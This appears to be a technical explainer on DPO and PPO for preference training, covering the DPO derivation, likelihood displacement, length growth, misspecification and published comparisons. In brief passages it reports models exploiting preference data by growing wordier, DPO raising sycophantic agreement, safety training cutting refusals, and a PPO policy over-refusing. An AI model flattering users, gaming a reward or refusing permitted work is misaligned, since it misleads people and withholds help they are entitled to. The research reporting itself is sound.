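The next step combines the reference model's probabilities and the rewards into one distribution:

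$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The *partition function* $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimize is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, the minimum is where the KL divergence is zero, at $\pi = \pi^*$. This is the same optimum as before, with its constant written out.

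Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. In the earlier example, with scores of 1.2 and 0.4 and β = 1, the optimal policy raised the better answer from 20% to 36%. The log of the ratio of the optimal policy's probability to the reference model's is therefore 0.58 for the better answer and −0.22 for the worse one. Adding log Z, which is 0.62, to both gives back the original scores and leaves the difference at 0.8.

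The last step puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$. With $Z(x)$ gone, an answer's score is β times its log-ratio, which Rafailov and colleagues call the *implicit reward*:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

DPO then uses the reward model's loss, with implicit rewards as the scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

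Training averages this over the pairs.

The promise that this leads to the same policy as PPO's objective depends on four assumptions:

- Raters choose between answers as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.
- The reference model gives every answer some probability, since otherwise the log-ratio is undefined.
- The policy can represent any distribution over answers, so that $\pi^*$ is within its reach.
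- The dataset has enough pairs, spread over enough of the possible answers, to determine the rewards.

PPO also relies on the Bradley-Terry model, but it does not require a policy that can represent every distribution, because it searches for the best policy the network can represent.

### What one update does

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\; \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

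A training step moves against the gradient, so the bracketed term pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong order, so pairs that the policy gets badly wrong have the most influence, as in reward model training. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simple version without this factor, the model's text could degenerate.

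Take β = 0.1 and a pair whose log-ratios are +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. Compared with the reference model, the policy makes the chosen answer about seven times as probable and the rejected answer about a twentieth as probable. The margin between the implicit rewards is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the rest follows from it:

| | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Probability of the right order | Loss | Gradient weight |
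|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Chosen answer more likely | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Both answers less likely | −5 | −10 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

In the last row, the chosen answer is about 150 times less probable under the policy than under the reference model, and the rejected answer is about 22,000 times less probable. The loss is the same as in the row above because it depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. The lost probability goes to other answers, and the dataset may contain no judgements of those.

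### When chosen answers become less likely

During DPO training, the average log-probability of the chosen answers can fall even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, such as rewordings of the chosen one, but harmful if it moves to much worse answers.

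The first experiments produced the effect with a single prompt and one-token answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 85% to 1% and raised that of "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered "Sure" from 98% to 39% and raised "Maybe", "No" and "Never". The chosen token also lost probability when the two tokens were opposites, but that probability went to variants of the chosen token, such as "yes" for "Yes".

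This happens because a model computes token probabilities by comparing its internal state with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. DPO moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" are similar, so the subtraction removes much of what they share. The remaining difference can point towards tokens with an unrelated or even opposite meaning.

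For longer answers, the similarity of the model's internal states matters too. If $H_w$ is the sum of these states over the tokens of the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - H_w \cdot H_w,$$

short for *centered hidden embedding similarity*. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. The higher the score, the more probability the chosen answers lost, and in the sets with the lowest scores they gained probability. Counting how many edits separate the two texts did not predict the effect.

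In the most worrying result, safety training with DPO made models refuse unsafe prompts less often. The team sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ranked refusals above compliance, and ran DPO. The model's refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and results were similar for both models on held-out prompts. No pair ranked compliance above refusal. But both models already refused most of the time, so for over 70% of prompts the pair consisted of two refusals, and training lowered the probability of the preferred refusal as well as the rejected one. A reward model picked the winner in these pairs and in pairs where both answers complied. Training on either kind of pair alone also lowered refusal rates.

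Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term to the loss to directly reward probability on the chosen answers also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal rate less. A team that can't compute CHES scores can at least discard pairs whose two answers do the same thing, and track the log-probability of the chosen answers during training.

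A falling log-probability for the chosen answers does not prove that training has failed, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* points out that the reference model has usually been trained with SFT on those answers, so any movement away from it makes them less likely on average. In its experiments, the win rate at first rose as the chosen answers lost probability, and fell only later. Razin and colleagues also think the drop is often harmless in general instruction training. It seems most dangerous when the two answers in a pair are nearly alike and the behaviour to avoid is very different from both.

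### Longer answers and over-optimisation

DPO can also exaggerate length. The log-ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so small changes per token add up to a large implicit reward when the answer is long. If raters tended to choose longer answers, the policy can fit many pairs by becoming wordier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* cites a finding by Park and colleagues that answers kept getting longer during DPO training after the win rate had stopped improving.

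How much DPO lengthens a model's answers depends on the preference pairs. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), two rounds of DPO tripled the average length of answers from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. One round on answers written by other models made Llama-3's answers about a sixth shorter. To check whether longer answers explain a gain, researchers usually compare win rates corrected for length. After training, Zephyr's win rate was 37% uncorrected and 33% corrected, up from 8% before training, so most of its gain was not due to length.

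A length penalty in the training loss only partly helps. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, models trained with this penalty still improved and then got worse as they moved away from the reference model, so length was not the only flaw that training exploited.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the preference data still contain errors and accidental patterns. The same paper reports training runs on Reddit summaries for models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven values of β. With a small β, which lets the model drift far from the reference model, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately.

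Neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly was closely related to the win rate. Many policies can have a low loss, as the example with log-ratios of −5 and −10 shows, and some of them produce poor text. The practical solution is to save several checkpoints during the first pass through the data, compare their answers with those of the SFT model, and keep the best checkpoint.

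### A policy that cannot represent the reward

More data and better optimisation should fix many of these problems, but perhaps not all. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, question the assumption that the policy can represent any distribution over answers. A language model has billions of weights but vastly more possible answers, so usually no setting of the weights gives implicit rewards that match the true ones. DPO then finds the closest fit, which depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

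One example of what can go wrong has three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single weight θ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three answers are equally likely and the average reward is 2.

Suppose almost every pair in the data compares A with C. Raters prefer A in 73% of these pairs, and DPO can only match that by increasing θ. With β = 2, training ends near θ = 0.5. The probability of A has risen to 51%, but that of B, the best answer, has fallen from 33% to 19%, because the one weight that raises A also lowers B. The average reward is now 1.88, lower than before training. The objective that DPO is meant to optimize has its maximum at about θ = −0.33, where the average reward is 2.13. PPO with an accurate reward model would move θ in that direction, and DPO would too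 if most pairs compared A with B.

The failure remains even with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, so it does not come from noise or a lack of data. It is harder to judge how much it matters for real models, because a language model is far more flexible than a policy with one weight. The general analysis also assumes a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference model, whereas common values of β are much smaller.

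Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a small learned correction to the implicit reward of each answer in the dataset. A penalty restricts these corrections to reward changes that would not alter the best policy the network can represent. The loss can then fit the preferences without moving the weights in the wrong direction.

Before training on a general preference dataset, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 25% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. It scored 27% after training with DPO and 39% with AuxDPO. DPO lowered its scores in some subjects, including history and law. However, Gopalan and colleagues were testing their own method, AuxDPO, and exam accuracy is an indirect measure of how well a model follows human preferences.

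### Running DPO

Teams usually run SFT, sample two answers per prompt from the resulting model, have raters choose between them, and then train on the pairs. Each training step computes the probability of both answers under the policy and the reference model. The loss can be written in a few lines with a library such as PyTorch. Because the reference model never changes, a team can instead compute its probabilities once and store them.

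Many teams reuse a public dataset, whose answers came from some other model. Rafailov and colleagues then recommend SFT on the dataset's chosen answers first, if the model that wrote them is not available. The reference model then starts closer to the text in the pairs. They used these settings in 2023:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| β | 0.1 (0.5 for Reddit summaries) |
| Learning rate | 0.000001, reached gradually over 150 steps |
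| Pairs per batch | 64 |
| Optimizer | RMSprop |

These are starting points for models of up to 6 billion parameters. β in particular needs testing because it controls how far the log-ratios have to move to fit the data. For a margin of 0.5, the log-ratios must differ by 5 when β is 0.1, but only by 1 when β is 0.5.

β gives weaker control over drift than in PPO, where every sampled answer pays the penalty during training. According to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum and not on the way there. It therefore makes sense to measure the KL divergence on freshly sampled answers as well as choosing β with care. One pass through the data is a sensible upper limit to begin with, given how early the Reddit models peaked.

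### Where the answers come from

On-policy pairs, in which both answers are sampled from the model being trained, are useful because they contain the model's typical mistakes, while answers from other models may be text it would rarely produce. But a weak model's own answers may both be poor, and the Llama-3 refusal experiment shows that they can also be too similar.

Sun and colleagues tested both kinds of data on three models over two rounds of DPO. The prompts and the off-policy answers came from the public dataset UltraFeedback. The reward model PairRM chose the better answer in every pair. The figures below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

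| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy, one round | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy, one round | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

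In the first round, Llama-3, which had already been through preference training, gained three times as much from its own (on-policy) answers as from off-policy ones. Zephyr, which had only been through SFT, did better with off-policy answers at first, then gained most from its own. Phi-2 never did better with on-policy answers, although the differences were small.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied answers to learn what raters like, and later good answers to refine its behavior. To check whether it also mattered who wrote the answers, they trained Zephyr on answers by Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, these helped about as little as Zephyr's own answers. In the second, they added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for UltraFeedback's and 12.5 for Zephyr's own. Quality and variety therefore explain much of the pattern,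 but Zephyr's own answers had some further advantage in the second round.

They also propose a test that takes little compute for choosing between on-policy and off-policy data. The reward model compares answers sampled from the model with the off-policy answers to the same prompts, and the test selects on-policy data if the model's own answers win more than half the time. Llama-3 won 62% of these comparisons before training, Zephyr 40% and Phi-2 23%. The test chose correctly in eight of the nine cases in the table, failing only for Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers.

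### Iterative and online DPO

Iterative DPO collects new preference pairs in rounds. In each round, the current policy answers a batch of prompts, a reward model or an LLM judge picks the better answers, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. Online DPO shortens the rounds so that the latest policy generates the answers for almost every training batch. Some versions also replace the reference model with the latest policy after each round, which lets the policy drift further from the original model over time.

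The loop gives DPO some of PPO's ability to find and correct the model's mistakes. It also brings back the need for sampling and usually for a reward model, along with the reward model's errors.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, studied such loops mathematically and found two ways they can fail when the KL penalty is weak and most of the data come from the current policy. If raters' preferences are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the policy can cycle too. A policy that mostly writes A produces comparisons in which C does well, so it shifts to C, then to B, and then back to A. If preferences have a clear order, the loop can instead concentrate nearly all the probability on one answer. Chen and colleagues also derived settings under which the loop is sure to converge. A stronger penalty and some data from outside the loop both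 help prevent these failures.

### IPO, SimPO and KTO

Dozens of variants change some part of the DPO loss. Three of them come up often as baselines.

*Identity Preference Optimization* (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, $(m - 1)^2$, where $m$ is the margin between the two implicit rewards. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin widens. If a dataset contains each pair only once, every preference looks certain, and DPO keeps pushing the log-ratios apart whatever β is. IPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 1, so it pulls wider margins back. In the Reddit experiments, IPO drifted less than DPO at the same β and was less prone to over-optimisation. This formula follows Raheja and Pochhi, while Chen and colleagues use a target margin of 1/2, so a β from one paper may not suit another paper's code.

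*Simple Preference Optimization* (SimPO) drops the reference model, so training needs one fewer model. It scores an answer by β times its average log-probability per token, and the chosen answer has to outscore the rejected one by a target margin γ. Averaging removes the direct advantage of long answers. However, without the reference model, nothing in the loss keeps the policy near its starting point.

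*Kahneman-Tversky Optimization* (KTO) trains on single answers labelled good or bad, such as those a user has marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, instead of preference pairs. It treats the two labels asymmetrically, following prospect theory, in which people feel losses more strongly than gains. KTO still uses a reference model. It suits teams that have plenty of user feedback but few direct comparisons.

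### The original tests against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks in 2023. In the first, GPT-2-large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Over 22 training runs across all the methods, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL distance, even when PPO could use the classifier in place of a learned reward model. This is the cleanest of the three results because it measures exactly the objective that both methods try to optimize, but the task is very simple.

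The second task was to summarize Reddit posts with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and preferred DPO's to the human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time, with each method at its best sampling temperature. At high temperatures, PPO's summaries became about as poor as those of the untrained model, while DPO's declined less. On news articles, which neither model had seen in training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

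People who compared Reddit summaries from DPO and PPO chose DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when prompted to look for concise summaries, and 47% when asked only which summary was better. Human raters agreed with one another on 65% of these comparisons, so the two methods were evidently close.

The third task, dialogue, had no proper PPO baseline. The team tried a publicly available PPO model but could not get it to beat the base model. As a rough stand-in for PPO, they used the best of 128 sampled answers, as scored by a reward model, and DPO did about as well or better. They had barely tuned β for DPO, which may have hurt its results. PPO's summarization result comes from one model and one implementation, so a better-tuned PPO could have closed the four-point gap.

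## Choosing between PPO and DPO

A well-tuned PPO model usually beats a DPO model trained on the same preference pairs, but on general chat tasks the lead is small. The lead is much larger when a program can check the answers, as with code, and it can disappear when a team spends little effort on tuning PPO. The choice of preference data matters more than the choice of method.

The original tests favoured DPO, and people still cite them. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, repeats the finding that DPO narrowly beat PPO at summarising Reddit posts. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made the main challenge to DPO's advantage in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They wanted to know why DPO models did so well on academic benchmarks when ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO.

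### A proof that DPO has more ways to go wrong

Xu and colleagues prove that, given the same preference data and perfect optimisation, DPO can reach every policy that PPO can, as well as some others.

DPO uses the reward model's loss with implicit rewards as the scores, so the lowest possible loss is the same for both methods. Suppose PPO optimises a reward model $r$ that has reached this loss. The implicit reward of the resulting policy differs from $r$ only by a constant that cancels within each pair, as in the derivation of DPO, so the policy also has the lowest possible DPO loss. So if PPO can find a policy that exploits an error in the reward model, DPO can find it too.

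To show that DPO can also reach policies that PPO can't, the team uses three possible answers and a single preference pair, in which A beats B:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A policy with the lowest DPO loss | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| PPO's policy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If the policy gives A and B the probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. This is zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive, so a policy can minimize the loss while putting 90% of its probability on C, an answer nobody judged. Under PPO, the optimal policy cannot do this, because its probability for C is a multiple of the reference model's, which is zero.

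The example depends on that zero. A real language model gives every answer some probability, and DPO's derivation assumes this. If the reference model gave C a probability of 0.1%, PPO could also end up with 90% on C if the reward model overrated it. With β = 0.1, C's score would need to be only about 0.84 higher than A's. The methods still differ in practice because PPO samples answers during training. When C appears, the KL penalty applies and the reward model may score C correctly, whereas DPO's loss never includes C.

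A small experiment with eight prompts and eight answers showed this difference. DPO raised the probability of one answer from 11% to 23% even though the data didn't include it. The reward model also overrated some missing answers, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

### Dialogue and safety

For dialogue, Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, a set of about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant replies. GPT-4 preferred PPO's reply to DPO's on 42 of 100 test prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this wide would turn up about one time in five. Human raters preferred PPO's reply 45% of the time and DPO's 29%, with 26% ties. A separate reward model, not used in training, scored PPO at 0.718, DPO at 0.611 and the SFT model at 0.532.

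The SafeRLHF dataset has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The team treated the more helpful answer as the preferred one if both were safe, and the safer answer otherwise. They started from a Llama-2-7B model trained with SFT on Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and measured helpfulness relative to Beaver, a released model.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
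| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| SFT on safe answers from SafeRLHF, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| SFT on safe answers from SafeRLHF, then PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

DPO's results depend heavily on the starting model and the choice of preference pairs. Some versions match PPO on safety and others come close on helpfulness, but none does both. Xu and colleagues use the DPO model with 95.8% safe answers in their main comparison, which makes DPO look safer but less helpful than other versions would.

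PPO also depends on the data. Without the pairs in which both answers were safe, its reward model learned only about safety. The policy then often refused to answer, and its helpfulness score fell to −8.04.

### Code, and how much PPO's settings matter

The largest gaps appeared on programming problems, where test cases replaced the reward model. In PPO, a program received a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. DPO trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs.

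On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, each 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that had passed the public tests. PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, the SFT model 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2%, and ordinary DPO none. The ordinary DPO model was writing meaningless code after one pass through the data, so its 0% reflects a collapsed training run and is probably weak evidence of how well DPO can do on code.

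PPO needed the right settings to achieve this result. Xu and colleagues began with a batch of 64 answers and added three changes one at a time. The scores below are reward model scores for dialogue and percentages of problems solved for code, with five attempts per problem on APPS and 1,000 on CodeContests.

| Training | HH-RLHF | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
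| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| PPO, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

Normalising the advantages means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The large batch was 512 answers in the team's default settings. The moving reference model slowly follows the policy, so the KL penalty does not tie the policy to the SFT model for the whole run.

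On APPS, PPO without these changes solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the SFT model it started from. A researcher who tested only this version would conclude that PPO does not work. On dialogue, the changes made little difference, and PPO scored well above DPO even without them.

PPO's advantage over SFT also depended on model size. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory problems and SFT solved 30.0%. Iterative DPO scored below SFT at all three sizes (7, 13 and 34 billion parameters).

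### The same data for both methods

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a broader comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They used both methods to train Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT, on five preference datasets. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs as DPO and took PPO's prompts from the same dataset. The table shows averages over six categories of skill, measured with eleven benchmarks. The SFT model scored 56.8.

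| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. The two methods scored nearly the same in factuality and instruction following.

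Coding is the only category in which PPO led on all five datasets. PPO's safety lead comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where training lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and to 67.3 with DPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were far more likely to work through maths problems step by step, which may explain part of the gain in reasoning.

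Changing the data had a much larger effect. Moving from Chatbot Arena to UltraFeedback added 6.3 points with either method, and DPO on UltraFeedback beat PPO on each of the other four datasets. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across the 14 datasets tested. The best data came from language models and had separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. These ratings mattered more than the quality of the models that wrote the answers.

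*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) supports this with newer datasets. It scores and filters several public DPO collections to build a mixture, UltraMix, that outperforms larger individual datasets.

Tülu 3, which describes a later model in the same family, found no advantage for PPO. The team trained a reward model on one of their DPO datasets, ran PPO on the same prompts, and got average scores similar to DPO's or slightly lower. They had trained the reward model only once, without trying to improve it, and thought more tuning might well raise PPO's scores. Since PPO also took much longer to run, they chose DPO for preference training.

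### Why the results differ

Tuning effort explains much of the disagreement over which method works better. Xu and colleagues tried several versions of PPO, but for DPO they mainly varied the batch size and β. The Tülu 3 developers did most of their preference experiments with DPO. In both projects, the method that the researchers worked on more did better.

Training settings can affect scores more than the choice between PPO and DPO. In an early Tülu 3 test on UltraFeedback, a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities over the length of the answer scored from 46.8 to 57.3, depending on the learning rate, β and the number of passes over the data. Ordinary DPO reached 55.2 and PPO's better run 55.5, both slightly below the SFT model's 55.7.

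PPO and DPO also differ in how many of the possible answers the preference data must cover. Raheja and Pochhi describe a theorem showing that, to be sure of finding the best policy, DPO needs data that cover the answers of every policy it might consider, while an online method such as PPO needs data that cover only the best policy's answers. A fixed dataset gives no direct signal about answers it lacks, but online training can sample them.

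Narrow data hurts PPO too, because its reward model is trained on the same preference pairs as DPO. When Xu and colleagues trained on only one part of HH-RLHF, PPO's gain over SFT fell from 0.186 to 0.070, just over a third of its original size, and DPO's fell from 0.083 to 0.012, about a seventh.

DPO has particular trouble when the answers in the data differ from the model's own. On APPS, iterative DPO solved 0.24% of the problems with the pretrained 13-billion-parameter Code Llama as its reference model and 12.8% with the SFT model as the reference. PPO solved 13.8% and 15.1%, respectively.

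Sampling from the current policy helps with this. On HH-RLHF, iterative DPO closed nearly two thirds of the gap between DPO and PPO in reward model score. GPT-4 still preferred PPO's response on 36 prompts and iterative DPO's on 28, with 36 ties. On code, however, iterative DPO did worse than SFT, even though its pairs were labelled almost perfectly using test cases.

The quality of the reward model also matters, but it is hard to measure in advance. Ivison and colleagues replaced PPO's 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same data. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 53% to 58%, but the average over all benchmarks rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the smaller reward model on more varied data raised its score on RewardBench, a test for reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average fell from 62.2 to 61.6.

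### What each model can represent

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, try to explain such results with one theory. They ask whether the reward model can represent the raters' true reward, and whether the policy can represent the best policy for that reward. They measure success by the true reward minus the KL penalty. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, there are four cases:

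| | The policy can represent the best policy | The policy cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **The reward model can represent the true reward** | Both methods reach the best policy | PPO does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better |
| **The reward model cannot** | DPO does at least as well as PPO, and sometimes better | Either can win |

In Gopalan and colleagues' example with three answers, DPO does worse because of the policy's limits. If the reward model is poor, PPO loses information that DPO could have learned directly from the preference pairs. When the reward model and the policy are limited in the same way, PPO and ordinary DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both.

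Shi and colleagues argue that the policy usually has the harder job. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, while DPO's policy has to learn how much each token improves the answers that could follow. The value of a token that doesn't end the answer is

$$q^*(y_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(q^*(s)/\beta)\big],$$

where $s$ is the next token. The value of the last token is the true reward.

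Suppose β = 1 and a sentence has two possible endings, a bad one with reward 0 and a good one with reward 2. If the reference model produces each ending half the time, the value of the token before them is log((1 + e²)/2) = 1.43. If it produces the good ending only 10% of the time, the value falls to 0.49, even though raters' preferences haven't changed. DPO's policy therefore has to learn a mixture of what raters like and what the reference model tends to write.

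DPO can therefore need more data. Shi and colleagues study two-token answers whose reward depends on only $k$ of the first token's $d$ features. With $n$ preference pairs, a reward model's error can shrink roughly as $k \log d / n$, while DPO's shrinks no faster than $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, $k \log d$ is about 69, compared with 1,000 for $d$.

That comparison ignores constants and assumes a method that searches for the best small set of features, which is impractical when there are many features. For a practical method, the team proves only the slower rate $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. DPO's limit applies when $n$ is at least on the order of $d^2$, and with that much data the slower rate is too slow to prove an advantage over DPO.

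Their experiments with GPT-2-large agreed with the theory. Online DPO did worse than reinforcement learning when the team froze half of the policy's layers and used the true reward, but better when they froze most of the reward model's layers and trained the whole policy. With few preference pairs, a separate reward model also learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did. But the team weakened the models on purpose, so these experiments do not show which case applies to an ordinary training run.

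Larger experiments by other teams give the theory mixed support. The results on code fit it best, since test cases provide an almost exact reward and PPO clearly outperformed DPO, but limits on what the policy can represent do not explain why one DPO run collapsed to 0%. Shi and colleagues also cite the SafeRLHF result as a case with a perfect reward signal, but PPO used a learned reward model in that experiment.

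In Ivison and colleagues' main comparison, the policy and the reward model had the same size and starting point. In that case, the theory predicts roughly a tie with unlimited data and a PPO lead with limited data. PPO did lead slightly, by 1.2 points on Chatbot Arena, the smallest dataset, and by an average of 0.55 on the other four. But it also led by 1.2 points on UltraFeedback, which was three times as large as Chatbot Arena.

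The original DPO tests are the hardest to explain. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's win in those tests to a weak reward model. But on the film reviews, DPO also beat a PPO run that used the true reward, where in theory PPO should do at least as well. Poor tuning of PPO seems the more likely cause.

### What developers use now

The recent open models described here use DPO after SFT and before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR replaces the reward model's score with a program that checks whether an answer is right, for example by comparing a number or running tests. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this order for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

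PPO's role has shrunk in these projects. Tülu 3 used it for RLVR but not for preference training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also used PPO for RLVR on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, but switched to GRPO for the 32-billion-parameter model and no longer needed a reward model. *Olmo 3* (2025) develops GRPO further and checks answers in several fields besides maths and code.

This sequence still includes DPO alongside GRPO. OLMo 3 reports that reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than straight after SFT. It also notes that most other recent open reasoning models use only some of the three stages, so the full pipeline is not standard across the field.

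DPO is still used in 2026, but it needs care. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. The developers trained it on OLMo 3's DPO data, which pair answers from a strong model with answers from a much weaker one. At first, DPO made the model less accurate than it was after SFT. They fixed this by turning off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the parts. They had set up those mechanisms for the higher learning rates of earlier stages.

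DPO can also train a model to behave in ways nobody intended. In OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, the rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with what the user says) more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after RLVR. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that training on pairs judged by GPT-4.1 produced less sycophantic agreement than training on pairs with one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model.

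### PPO and DPO as baselines today

DPO is the natural baseline for a method that learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds PPO's clipping to the DPO loss and tests the result against DPO, IPO and KTO. These baselines are suitable, but the comparison does not show whether the method beats PPO. The models tested also have at most about a billion parameters.

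A method that samples new answers during training should also be compared with iterative DPO or PPO, because its advantage over DPO may come from the fresh samples. When a program can check the answers, the comparison should include GRPO as well. Liu and colleagues associate GRPO with checkable rewards and DPO with human preferences, but GRPO can also use a reward model's scores.

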